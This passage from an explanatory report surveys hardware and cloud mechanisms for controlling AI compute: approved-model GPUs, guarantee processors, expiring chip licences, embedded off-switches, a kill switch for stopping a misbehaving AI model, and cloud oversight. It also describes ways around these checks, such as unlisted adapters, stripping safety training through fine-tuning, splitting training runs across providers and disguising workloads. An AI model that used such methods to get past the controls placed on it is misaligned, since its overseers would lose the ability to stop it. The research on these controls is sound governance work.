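People rarely run an open model exactly as its developer published it. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, or they compress it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the eight-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to 4, so it fits on a cheaper card. Either change produces a new fingerprint. If 200 people published fine-tuned versions and each version came in ten compressed forms, the authority would have 2,000 more files to consider for one original model.

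The GPU could accept files that are nearly the same as an approved model. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training with small changes to the weights, so a GPU that allowed harmless changes might also allow harmful ones.

Some fine-tuning leaves the original file unchanged. The user keeps the approved weights W and trains a small correction, stored in a separate file called an adapter. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, where A and B are two narrow tables of numbers. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A and B might together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The GPU's fingerprint check on W would still pass, even though the model behaved differently. To prevent this, the approved AI program would have to reject adapters that were not on the list.

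The 2026 post would exempt models below Anthropic's ASL-3 capability level, a safety category for more dangerous models, so the rule wouldn't affect most hobbyists. But to apply this exemption, the GPU would have to determine how capable an unfamiliar model is. A fingerprint contains no information about capability, and the number of weights is only a rough guide to it.

### The guarantee processor

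Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor is a more developed answer to the problem of disguised data. It would check what the AI chip does with its numbers instead of relying on how the user labels them.

Their 25 design goals include letting developers prove facts about their past and future jobs, and letting outsiders confirm that the device contains no hidden controls. The device should also work with several makers' chips and be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimate that it could add 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

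The guarantee processor would sit in the same secure enclosure as the AI chip, between it and the outside world. It could be much smaller than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. A small, slow processor is easier for outsiders to inspect, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing Nvidia's secrets. Users who distrusted every manufacturer could install three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer, and follow the majority.

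In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor can then read or block them without trusting the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider several positions for the interlock. The closer it is to the chip's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. They also estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt all the traffic at each point:

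| Position on an H100 | Data per second | Share of computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | About 3,000 GB | About 11% |
| On the fast links to other GPUs | 900 GB | About 3% |
| On the route to the wider network | 128 GB | About 0.5% |

They recommend starting with the network card, because other companies can make one without redesigning the GPU. A network card can also read the GPU's memory, though a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings in transit. It suits a large training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data. It would be much less useful in a home computer, where a downloaded model goes from the disk to the GPU without passing through the network card.

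### Declaring the calculation

The interlock reads a stream of numbers, but it also needs information about what they are for. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require the developer to declare every operation, such as "multiply block A by block B and store the result in block C". Together, the declarations form a compute graph, a map of how each block of numbers came from earlier ones.

Developers could declare the whole graph in advance or one operation at a time. Declaring it in advance lets the guarantee processor reject a job before it starts, but doesn't suit models that choose their next step based on the data. Many large language models do this by sending each word to a few specialised parts of the network.

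The guarantee processor then checks random pieces of the work. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 69 billion multiplications and gives 16.8 million results. Recalculating 500 of those results takes about two million multiplications. If the chip had secretly done a different job, nearly all the results would be wrong and the first check would probably expose it. If only 1 per cent were wrong, 500 checks would find none of them about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

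Random checks confirm that the chip did the declared work, but they don't rule out other work. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the graph with the chip's memory, power use and timing, but they leave open how well this would stop a determined attacker.

Their most detailed example is a limit on the number of operations that go into a model. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, the first would count its own 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, which would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

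A developer could cheat by importing the results of an earlier training run as "outside data". To prevent this, the interlock fingerprints incoming data and checks that an auditor has approved it. The same check could enforce an approved list of models. The graph shows which blocks the chip uses as tables in its multiplications, so the guarantee processor could look for weights by their role and compare their fingerprints with the list.

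Somebody would still have to write a rule that distinguishes a neural network from a physics simulation. This is easier with an accurate graph than with power use, because the graph contains the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne expect simple properties, such as the number of linked chips, to be fairly easy to check, but recognising a particular kind of training would take more research. One suggestion they make is to have a language model on the device read the logs and look for disguised work.

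Storing the logs is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. A job running on 100,000 chips would therefore produce about a gigabyte a second, so the guarantee processors would have to share the checking and keep only summaries.

### Changing the rules

Ordinary firmware needs only one signature, which is why a single mistake in 2021 was enough to release a driver without Nvidia's full mining limiter. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough members of a fixed group had signed them, for example three out of five. It would count only one signature from each member. Adjusting the rules slightly could require fewer signatures than replacing them completely, and an update could change who belongs to the group.

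Petrie and colleagues leave open who belongs to the group, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to several governments. An owner could try to keep the old rules by never installing the new ones. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the processor receives regular updates, perhaps every three months.

### What people have built so far

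In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measured a chip's power use in detail and an enclosure prototype that used radio signals to detect tampering. They proposed a $10 million to $100 million project to develop a complete system. Designing the guarantee processor would take about 10 to 40 person-years, and the system of declarations and checks would take about 24. They thought deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fitted existing hardware easily.

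A team listed in the PL Network directory of technology projects is designing GPUs that would check their own use against rules and disable themselves after a violation. In its undated entry, the team claims to have demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other events. The 2026 forum post's author has also published a proof of concept for the certificate check. It runs on a security feature of AMD's CPUs because CUDA's code is not public. None of these descriptions mentions a working interlock.

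### What an H100 can prove

Nvidia already sells GPUs that can produce signed evidence about themselves. The two generations before the H100 added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old firmware. The H100 added a record of the start-up process that outsiders can check, and it was the first GPU with confidential computing, which hides a running job from the machine's operator. Nvidia opened this feature to selected users in July 2023 and made it generally available for single GPUs with CUDA 12.4.

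In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the H100 attests to its condition. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. During secure boot, the chip derives a second key from this secret and the firmware's fingerprints, then uses the second key to sign a report of 64 records. Each record holds a fingerprint of an item such as the firmware or a setting.

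The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not cancelled the GPU's certificate. It then compares the fingerprints with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver. If everything matches, the customer knows that the GPU is genuine, runs the expected firmware and has the right security settings. The report doesn't list the models the GPU runs.

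Other software can extend the record. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signing a log of the programs and data used to train a model. An auditor with the full log could check which software the developer used. This comes closer to an approved list, but it only produces evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that the developer could still run other software without logging it.

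### Why confidential computing doesn't refuse a job

Confidential computing protects the customer from the company that owns the machine. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain that the H100 can set aside about 90 per cent of its memory as a protected region that the rest of the computer cannot read. The customer's data crosses the computer encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it inside that region. If the customer loads an unapproved model, the same protection hides it from the company.

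Confidential mode also hides some of the signs a detector would use. Petrie and Aarne list the chip's performance counters among the readings a guarantee processor could check, but the H100 turns those counters off in this mode so that they cannot leak information about the job.

The owner can turn confidential mode off and restart the GPU, which then runs any program as usual. A bad attestation report has no effect unless somebody asks for it and acts on it. A customer might refuse to send private data to that GPU, but the owner can still use it.

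Nvidia planned for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, to protect jobs that run on several GPUs and to speed up encrypted transfers. Both changes make confidential computing more practical for large models, but neither adds a check on which model is running.

An approved-list GPU would also need stronger security than Nvidia has aimed for. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design doesn't cover attackers who open the chip's packaging, as a hostile owner might. The design also depends on similar protection in the main processor, where researchers keep finding flaws. When Gu and colleagues tested the H100, they found that it encrypted the contents of its commands but left some information about them readable. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

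GPUs already restrict what their owners can do with protected films. When a graphics card plays one, it keeps the decoded pictures in a closed area of memory and lets only the display circuit send them out. Nvidia's first experiments with confidential computing grew out of this feature. The protection works because the film arrives encrypted and only approved devices receive the key, so it doesn't stop a device from playing unencrypted video.

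AI developers could use the same method. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only particular guarantee processors can unlock it, which would let a developer supply it to another country with the safeguards in place. This controls where that model can run, but the chip can still run other models. It also doesn't restrict open-weight models, which are already stored unencrypted on thousands of disks.

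### The record of games consoles

Games consoles are the longest-running test of graphics chips that run only signed software, and the results vary widely. Their makers control the hardware, the system software and the list of games, but owners can attack the machines at home for as long as they like.

| Console | On sale from | Time before a lasting public method of running unsigned software |
|---|---|---|
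| Xbox | 2001 | A few months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Nearly four years |
| Xbox One | 2013 | More than ten years |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | About a year |

The Switch is the closest comparison to an approved-list GPU because it uses an Nvidia chip. Hackers found a mistake in the start-up code that Nvidia had built permanently into the chip, so no update could repair the consoles already sold, and Nintendo could correct the mistake only in new ones. The same mistake in an approved-list GPU would defeat step 1 of the five-step check above and make the remaining steps useless.

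A device that checks its programs can still be taken over through the data those programs read. Some signed games for the original Xbox mishandled saved-game files, and a specially made file could take control of the console through the game. An approved AI program would have to avoid the same kind of mistake when reading large files of weights.

Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, a general-purpose operating system, but stopped Linux from making full use of the graphics chip. Scientists liked the console as a cheap computer, and the US Air Force built a cluster from more than 1,700 of them. Sony removed the Linux option in 2010, after a hacker used it to attack the console's security. Other hackers broke that security within months, and some argued that removing Linux had given skilled people a reason to try.

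From 2016, Xbox One owners could pay Microsoft a small fee to run home-made programs in a mode separate from commercial games. This probably helped protect the console from hacking, because hobbyists could experiment without defeating its security, although Microsoft had also designed the hardware to resist owners who opened it. A GPU restricted to approved models could not offer such a mode, because hobbyists could use it to run any model they wanted.

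Console makers can also ban an altered console from online play, which many owners would hate to lose. GPU makers lack this penalty because a GPU running a private chatbot doesn't need the maker's network, unless the design forces it to connect.

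## How could a GPU stop working when its licence runs out?

Unlike an approved list, a plain licence check needs no information about the job. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself, without a constant connection. O'Gara and colleagues describe the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner obtains another licence.

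### Why permission should expire

Petrie chose a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip works only while it keeps receiving new approvals. An "off" signal would be less reliable because a thief could block it by keeping the chip offline in a metal-lined room, and the authorities might not know where to send it anyway. With a dead man's switch, a chip hidden this way would receive no new approvals and would stop working.

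Expiring licences can also hurt honest owners who lose the connection they need to renew them. With a one-day licence, a stolen chip is useless by the next day, but a two-day network failure also stops a hospital's GPUs. A 90-day licence gives the hospital plenty of time to reconnect, but a thief may be able to use the chip for three months.

### One security block, step by step

Petrie's embedded off-switch is a design on paper. It would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block works independently of the others:

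1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block holds back one function that the chip needs.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which engineers call a nonce.
3. Other circuits on the chip collect the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, for example a regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with its private key. The signed number is the licence.
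5. The block uses the matching public key to check the signature, and checks that the licence is for the number it generated.
6. If both checks pass, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
7. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops its function again.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If the authoriser signed only the message "this chip may run", the owner could record it and reuse it every day. A block that requires a signature on a new number each time rejects old licences.

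The blocks also have to be inside the GPU. A separate security chip would need to send the GPU a signal to start work, and an attacker could copy that signal.

A block can control a very simple function. In Petrie's example, a switch reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks could control additions. If even a few blocks stopped, packets would go missing or sums would be wrong, and the whole calculation would be faulty.

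### Size and repeated numbers

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator may need only about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 for the whole block. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, though Petrie warns that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

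If a block generated the same number twice, an old licence would work again. In a footnote, Petrie estimates how many licences the authoriser might issue, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. The stated total is 36 × 10¹², but those inputs multiply to 3.65 × 10¹². The stated total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses elsewhere.

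The mistake makes no practical difference, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit numbers. Even with the larger total of 36 trillion numbers, the chance that a new number matches one from an earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁵, and the chance that any two of the 36 trillion are the same is about two in a trillion.

A more practical problem is that the numbers have to leave the building. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes and notes that this may worry operators of data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet, because secrets could leave by the same route. The amount could be larger. Each number takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes, the size of the eight-billion-weight model in the earlier examples. An inspector could not tell random numbers from well-encrypted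 weights by looking at them.

### The argument from redundancy

Petrie argues that the embedded off-switch reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack because a single success is enough. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most or all of its off-switch blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

If an attacker with an ion beam has a 99.9 per cent chance of bypassing each block without ruining the chip, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. At one minute per block, each chip would also take a week. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

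The paper describes several ways to make each alteration harder. The features on AI chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely. Designers could also place the security transistors right next to the ones that do useful work, so that an editing mistake would break the chip, and give each block several copies of its counter. Petrie expects the main opponent to be a secret, well-funded project with a budget of around $1 billion. Stopping a state is a more ambitious aim, since a state might have people in the chip's design team or factory.

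Ansari points out that blocks spread across the chip are exposed, with no single protective boundary around them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect with a casing, but an attacker has only one target to defeat.

### Flaws that every block shares

If all 10,000 blocks are copies of one circuit, they share its flaws, so an attacker may not have to defeat them one at a time, as the redundancy argument assumes. For example, if the signature check accepted a certain kind of badly formed licence, one forged file could open every block on every chip. An attacker who found a way to make the random number generators repeat earlier numbers could keep using old licences.

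Petrie therefore suggests mixing different designs on the same chip:

| Type of block | What a licence has to match | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | A random number, signed with the authoriser's private key | Theft of secrets from the chip, which holds only the public key |
| Counter instead of random numbers | The block's identity and a count of past licences, also signed | A faulty random number generator |
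| Shared secret key | A random number, processed with a 256-bit key that the block also stores | Quantum computers that could break common signature methods |
| No cryptography | 50 bits from a long secret stored in the block | A flaw in any of the cryptographic methods |

If each type made up a quarter of the 10,000 blocks, an attacker who broke one type would still face 7,500 working blocks.

In the last type, each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. The owner sees every licence, so 100 licences could reveal up to half of the secret. If they did, the owner would know, on average, 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. Petrie estimates that trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities would take about a year at one guess a second.

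This estimate seems too optimistic if the block picks new positions after each wrong guess. Some picks will consist mostly of bits the owner already knows, so the owner would need only about 1.8 million guesses on average, or three weeks at one guess per second. To prevent this, the block would have to keep requesting the same 50 bits until it received the right answer, even after a restart.

Some attacks could affect every type of block at once. A sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a step, and the blocks on a chip may share a power supply. Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times and reset their allowances if they detect such a change. An attacker might also rewrite a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls, so designers would need to confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks.

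The same mistake in many chips could also stop those with valid licences. Petrie thinks chip designers can manage this risk as they do with the many other ready-made circuits they use. But a software update could not repair a fault in the circuit itself, so the owner might have to replace a blocked chip.

### Stolen keys and lost connections

If someone steals the authoriser's private key, having thousands of blocks doesn't help, because the thief could sign valid licences for every block that uses the matching public key. In the main design, the factory builds the public key permanently into the circuit, so after a theft nobody could replace it in chips already sold.

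Petrie suggests keeping private keys in specialised security hardware and requiring several independent parties to approve each use. Different batches of chips could also have different keys, so that one theft would unlock only one batch. Destroying the keys would be as serious as stealing them, because every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore suggests storing encrypted backups in several places. Deciding who should hold the keys is both a political and a technical question.

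Licences that last several days would give operators time to restore a failed network. Petrie also suggests satellite links, or carrying the numbers and licences on storage devices. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut, a data centre would need new licences before it could resume work, even if the old ones had days left.

Data-centre chips run almost continuously, so this may be tolerable for them. It would be a bigger nuisance for a gamer who switches the computer off every night, who would need a connection each time it starts. The authoriser would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and two renewals a day. At the same rate per chip, 100 million gaming cards would need 23 million a second.

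### The quicker firmware licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, an earlier proposal by the same author, puts a single licence check in the firmware. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The firmware accepts it only if the regulator's signature is valid, the identity matches and the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. The chip then counts down the cycles and stops at zero. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

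The main advantage is that this could be built and deployed quickly. The 2024 paper estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the maker could add it to new and already sold chips within a year, while a better-protected hardware version would take two to four years. The paper also expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of jobs.

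It is also easier to defeat. An attacker might find a flaw in one signed version of the firmware, steal the maker's signing key, or interfere with the counter or the mechanism that halts the chip. The paper recommends comparing several counters and cancelling the rest of the licence if they don't match. Physical attacks would still be possible, but according to the paper they would probably be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

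Recording which licences the chip has used is difficult. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy and restore it later, which makes a used licence look new. The chip could blow an eFuse for each licence instead, but it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 eFuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Turning the chip off also wastes the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the eFuses sooner.

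In the paper's alternative, the chip generates a random number as its licence request each time it starts, like the blocks in the later design. This also limits stockpiling, because an owner can't obtain a licence for a number the chip hasn't generated yet.

### A kill switch that waits for a signal

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, takes the opposite approach to the dead man's switch. The GPU works normally until a trusted outside monitor sends a 64-byte command to disable it or slow it down. A small circuit finds the command in data on its way to memory, checks it with a secret key stored on the chip, and uses a counter to reject old commands. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model.

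Forzani wrote the design in the code engineers use to describe circuits and tested it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The design accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched the restriction on and off correctly. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. The design is further developed than the embedded off-switch, but it has not yet been manufactured as a chip.

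Forzani also tried hiding the command in ordinary sentences, presumably so that nobody could recognise and block it. The command's bytes are encoded in the numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence's meaning, so the GPU has to run a language model to recover them. Forzani found two weaknesses: software can detect the sentences because their wording is statistically unusual, and the decoding program behaves differently from normal inference.

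This kill switch would not stop a stolen chip in a shielded room, because the command would never reach it. Someone who extracted the stored secret might also be able to forge a command that switches the chip back on. The design makes more sense in a data centre whose operator wants to stop a misbehaving AI model and can make sure the command arrives. In another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) designed a milder response that slows the GPU by cutting off part of its shared memory.

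### What chipmakers and lawmakers have done

Ansari lists on-chip counting of operations, including the embedded off-switch, among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Nvidia's current fleet-monitoring software reports where a customer's GPUs are and how they are performing, but it can't switch them off. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia deliberately left out any way to disable them, to avoid fears of a hidden kill switch. Installing the software was optional at first. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has since said it will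 require the software at GPU rental companies outside the US, but only to check the hardware's identity and location.

As of November 2026, there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled a customer's chips for breaking export controls, according to *Kill switch* (Sharma, 2026).

Bill Foster, a US congressman who designed chips as a physicist, plans a bill for 2027 under which each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. It would be stricter than the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), that act would let the authorities locate diverted chips but not disable them. Foster had originally told Reuters that he planned a bill covering both the tracking of chips and ways to stop them from starting up.

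### A licence covers games as well as AI

These licences apply to every job, so none of them would make a GPU refuse only AI workloads. A block that routes packets left or right handles too little information to distinguish a chatbot's packets from a weather forecast's.

This matters little if the aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips worthless, or to enforce the worldwide pause on large training runs that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. In those cases, the authorities want the chip to do nothing. It matters much more for ank's plan, which was meant to let games run as before.

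Before issuing a licence, a regulator could ask how the owner intends to use the chip. The form in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* could include the owner's identity, purpose and location. But the chip cannot check the stated purpose, so someone who applied for a licence to play games could use the chip to run a chatbot.

Petrie leaves licences that would permit only specific model weights or approved workloads to future work, and gives no circuit for them. Such a licence would need a way to connect the signed permission to the numbers the chip is multiplying. This would pose the same difficulty as an approved list, because the weights reach the GPU as ordinary data.

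## Would it help to keep all GPUs in data centres and rent them out?

In the version that ank came to prefer, people would keep simple terminals with a screen, a keyboard and a network connection, and all GPU work would run on servers that a company or an international body controls. Users could still rent a GPU there and earn money by letting others use it when they didn't need it.

Keeping all GPUs in data centres would help mainly because users would never touch the chips. A gamer needs access to the machine to patch a driver, load old firmware or reuse an expired licence, and a company needs it to open the casing. The operator could also correct its own mistakes. If it released a faulty driver, as Nvidia did in 2021, it could replace the driver on its servers, and old copies would be useless because users couldn't install them there.

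The terminals would have to be very simple, because an ordinary processor can run a small AI model without a GPU. The eight-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up 4 gigabytes when compressed. A PC that can read 50 gigabytes a second from memory could run it at up to about 12 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a usable chatbot. To prevent this, the terminals would need weak processors or very little memory, which would make them poor PCs.

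Even with every GPU in a data centre, the operator would still have to work out what each job is, because a chip there receives the same multiplications as one under a desk.

### Fixed menus and empty machines

An operator can avoid most of that problem by choosing the programs itself. In a cloud-gaming service such as Nvidia's GeForce NOW, the games run on the company's servers. The player sends button presses and receives video, and has no way to upload a model. The operator in effect enforces an approved list by installing only the programs on it.

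Scientists and software developers, however, need an empty machine on which they can run their own code. Cloud companies already rent these out, but with these the operator does have to work out whether a job is AI. A remote-only scheme would probably offer fixed menus to most people and empty machines to registered customers. Small developers would face much the same paperwork as under an approved list.

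### What an operator can see

The idea of using cloud companies to check on AI developers comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues. It gives cloud companies four roles: protecting the models on their servers, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and block suspicious payments. The paper considers only the largest AI developers, while ank's plan would supervise everyone who uses a GPU in some way.

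They interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones to find out what operators already know:

| Information | What it can reveal | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who is renting | Fake much of it |
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most work the customer can have done | Very difficult or impossible |
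| Power use and traffic between machines | Type and size of the job | Alter the job, probably making it slower |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Type and size of the job | Alter the job, probably making it slower |
| Code and data | Exactly what the job is | No need, because operators don't normally look |

An operator can use a customer's bill to rule out a large training run without knowing anything about the job. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 30,000 chip-days. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100s would need 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, the customer could have performed only about 0.6 per cent of those operations. The estimate assumes that the chips run at 34 per cent of their top speed, but even at full speed the customer would stay below 2 per cent.

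Bills don't reveal what a small job is for, because a customer who rents one GPU for an evening would pay the same to play a game or run a chatbot.

Power use and network traffic reveal more. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, equivalent to a steady 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm. A large training run exchanges little data with the internet, while a game sends out a constant stream of video and a chatbot sends only a little text. But a customer could disguise a chatbot as a game by having it render its answers as video.

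Operators could also ask customers to declare their jobs in advance, then compare the declarations with the readings. Classifiers can do much of this comparison, though they are less reliable against disguises they weren't trained on.

An operator that finds a violation can close the account immediately, but blocking one particular model is harder. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that operators couldn't do this without reading the customer's code or data, which their contracts generally forbid.

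### Identity checks

When a company wants to rent a large cluster, the operator would run checks like the "know your customer" checks banks use, establishing who really owns the company and what it wants the chips for. For difficult cases, Heim and colleagues suggest a stricter procedure from finance, in which the bank may commission an intelligence report on the customer. It is affordable to check a few dozen AI developers this way, but not everyone who wants to rent a GPU to play games.

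The US began to require identity checks on foreign customers under its 2023 executive order on AI, which a new order revoked in January 2025. Ansari rates billing records as usable today but identity checks only as "near-term", mainly because providers would have to coordinate.

An identity check doesn't reveal what a job does, so a customer with a spotless record can still run an unapproved model. But it would help investigators know whom to question after an incident, and it would make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name.

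### Customers who divide their work

An AI developer could split a training run into smaller jobs so that no single job triggers a report, as criminals sometimes do with large payments.

If providers had to report any run above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could avoid the rule by splitting a run across ten of them. It could rent 60,000 H100s from one provider for nine days, save the partly trained model, and continue at the next. Each provider would count only 10²⁵ operations, but would also see one customer using 60,000 chips at once, enough to pass the limit in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

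The developer could instead rent 6,000 chips from each of the ten providers for the full 90 days. Neither the rate nor the total would then stand out at any one provider. But the chips would have to exchange updates to the model's weights between data centres, which slows training unless they do it rarely. Operators usually meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, so heavy traffic with a rival's data centre could expose the developer.

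A chatbot service is much easier to divide, and a hundred small accounts can do the work of one large one.

The obvious remedy is for providers to pool their records. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim. Each provider would count a customer's chip-hours, without reading any code, and raise a warning at set fractions of the limit. Customers might then move to countries without such rules. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

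They also warn about operators that develop AI themselves, as Google does, or have close financial ties to an AI developer. Operators and developers both gain from fast progress in AI, so they have a strong reason to collude on false reports. The suggested safeguards include outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### Jobs that the operator cannot read

Confidential computing hides a running job from the machine's operator, which makes supervision harder. A hospital or an AI company may refuse to use somebody else's computers without it, and a remote-only rule would leave them no computers of their own to use instead. The case for confidential computing therefore grows stronger as a country moves more work into shared data centres.

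An operator would still have the bills, the power readings and the volume of traffic, but not the chip's performance counters.

The same technology might let customers prove facts about a confidential job without revealing its contents. For instance, a developer could show that it had run a required safety test or had left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing the model. The operator could then refuse any confidential job that lacked the required proof. Heim and colleagues encourage this work but noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. Someone would also have to write the rule that the proof must satisfy, and "this job contains no AI" is as hard to define in a data centre as anywhere else.

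### How late would a game be?

A game at 60 frames a second has 1,000 ÷ 60 = 16.7 milliseconds to calculate each frame. A GPU at home sends the finished frame straight to the screen. If the GPU is in the cloud, the button press first has to reach the server, which calculates the frame, compresses it and sends it back to the terminal to be decompressed.

If the network round trip takes 20 milliseconds, and compressing and decompressing the picture take 5 milliseconds each, the picture arrives 30 milliseconds later than it would from a GPU at home. At 60 frames a second, that is a delay of nearly two frames. The game still runs smoothly at 60 frames a second, because the server starts on the next frame while the last one is travelling, but it responds late to the player's input.

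Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip, and more in practice because cables take detours. An operator therefore needs data centres near its gamers, and can't easily use idle GPUs on one continent to serve gamers on another in the evening.

Nvidia requires a network delay below 80 milliseconds for GeForce NOW and recommends less than 40. In 2025 the company reported that, on a good connection, its newest servers had cut the total delay from mouse click to changed picture to below 30 milliseconds in the shooting game Overwatch 2. The servers ran the game at 360 frames a second, or 2.8 milliseconds a frame, so a very fast server can make up for some of the network's delay.

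Independent measurements are older and show worse performance. Iqbal, Khalid and Shahzad tested GeForce NOW, Google Stadia and Amazon Luna in *Dissecting Cloud Gaming Performance with DECAF* (2021). Processing in the data centre caused up to 74 per cent of the delay. The services struggled to maintain 60 frames a second in high definition, even on connections much faster than they specified. When data loss rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, at least one service cut its video data rate to less than a sixth of its previous level.

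Rendering in a remote data centre would degrade virtual reality more than ordinary games. Designers commonly aim for no more than about 20 milliseconds between a head movement and the new picture, because a longer delay can make people feel sick. Headsets can hide some of the delay by shifting the last picture just before they show it, but this requires some graphics hardware in the headset.

Robots, vehicles and other machines that have to react safely on their own need their chips on board, so a remote-only rule would need exceptions for them. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 1.5 metres during a 50-millisecond delay, but 60 metres if the connection drops for two seconds. Buyers who wanted a private GPU would then look for one inside an exempt machine, such as a robot.

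Many people also lack a connection good enough for streaming games. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline. High-definition games on GeForce NOW need about 25 megabits a second, or 11 gigabytes an hour, which would quickly use up the data allowance on many mobile contracts. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 480 milliseconds to make the round trip, which is a delay of about 29 frames in a game running at 60 frames a second.

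The network delay from using a remote GPU hardly affects chatbots, because users don't mind if an answer starts 50 milliseconds late. The same delay does more harm to games, so remote-only computing is a poor fit for a plan meant to preserve games and restrict AI.

### AI chips only in monitored facilities

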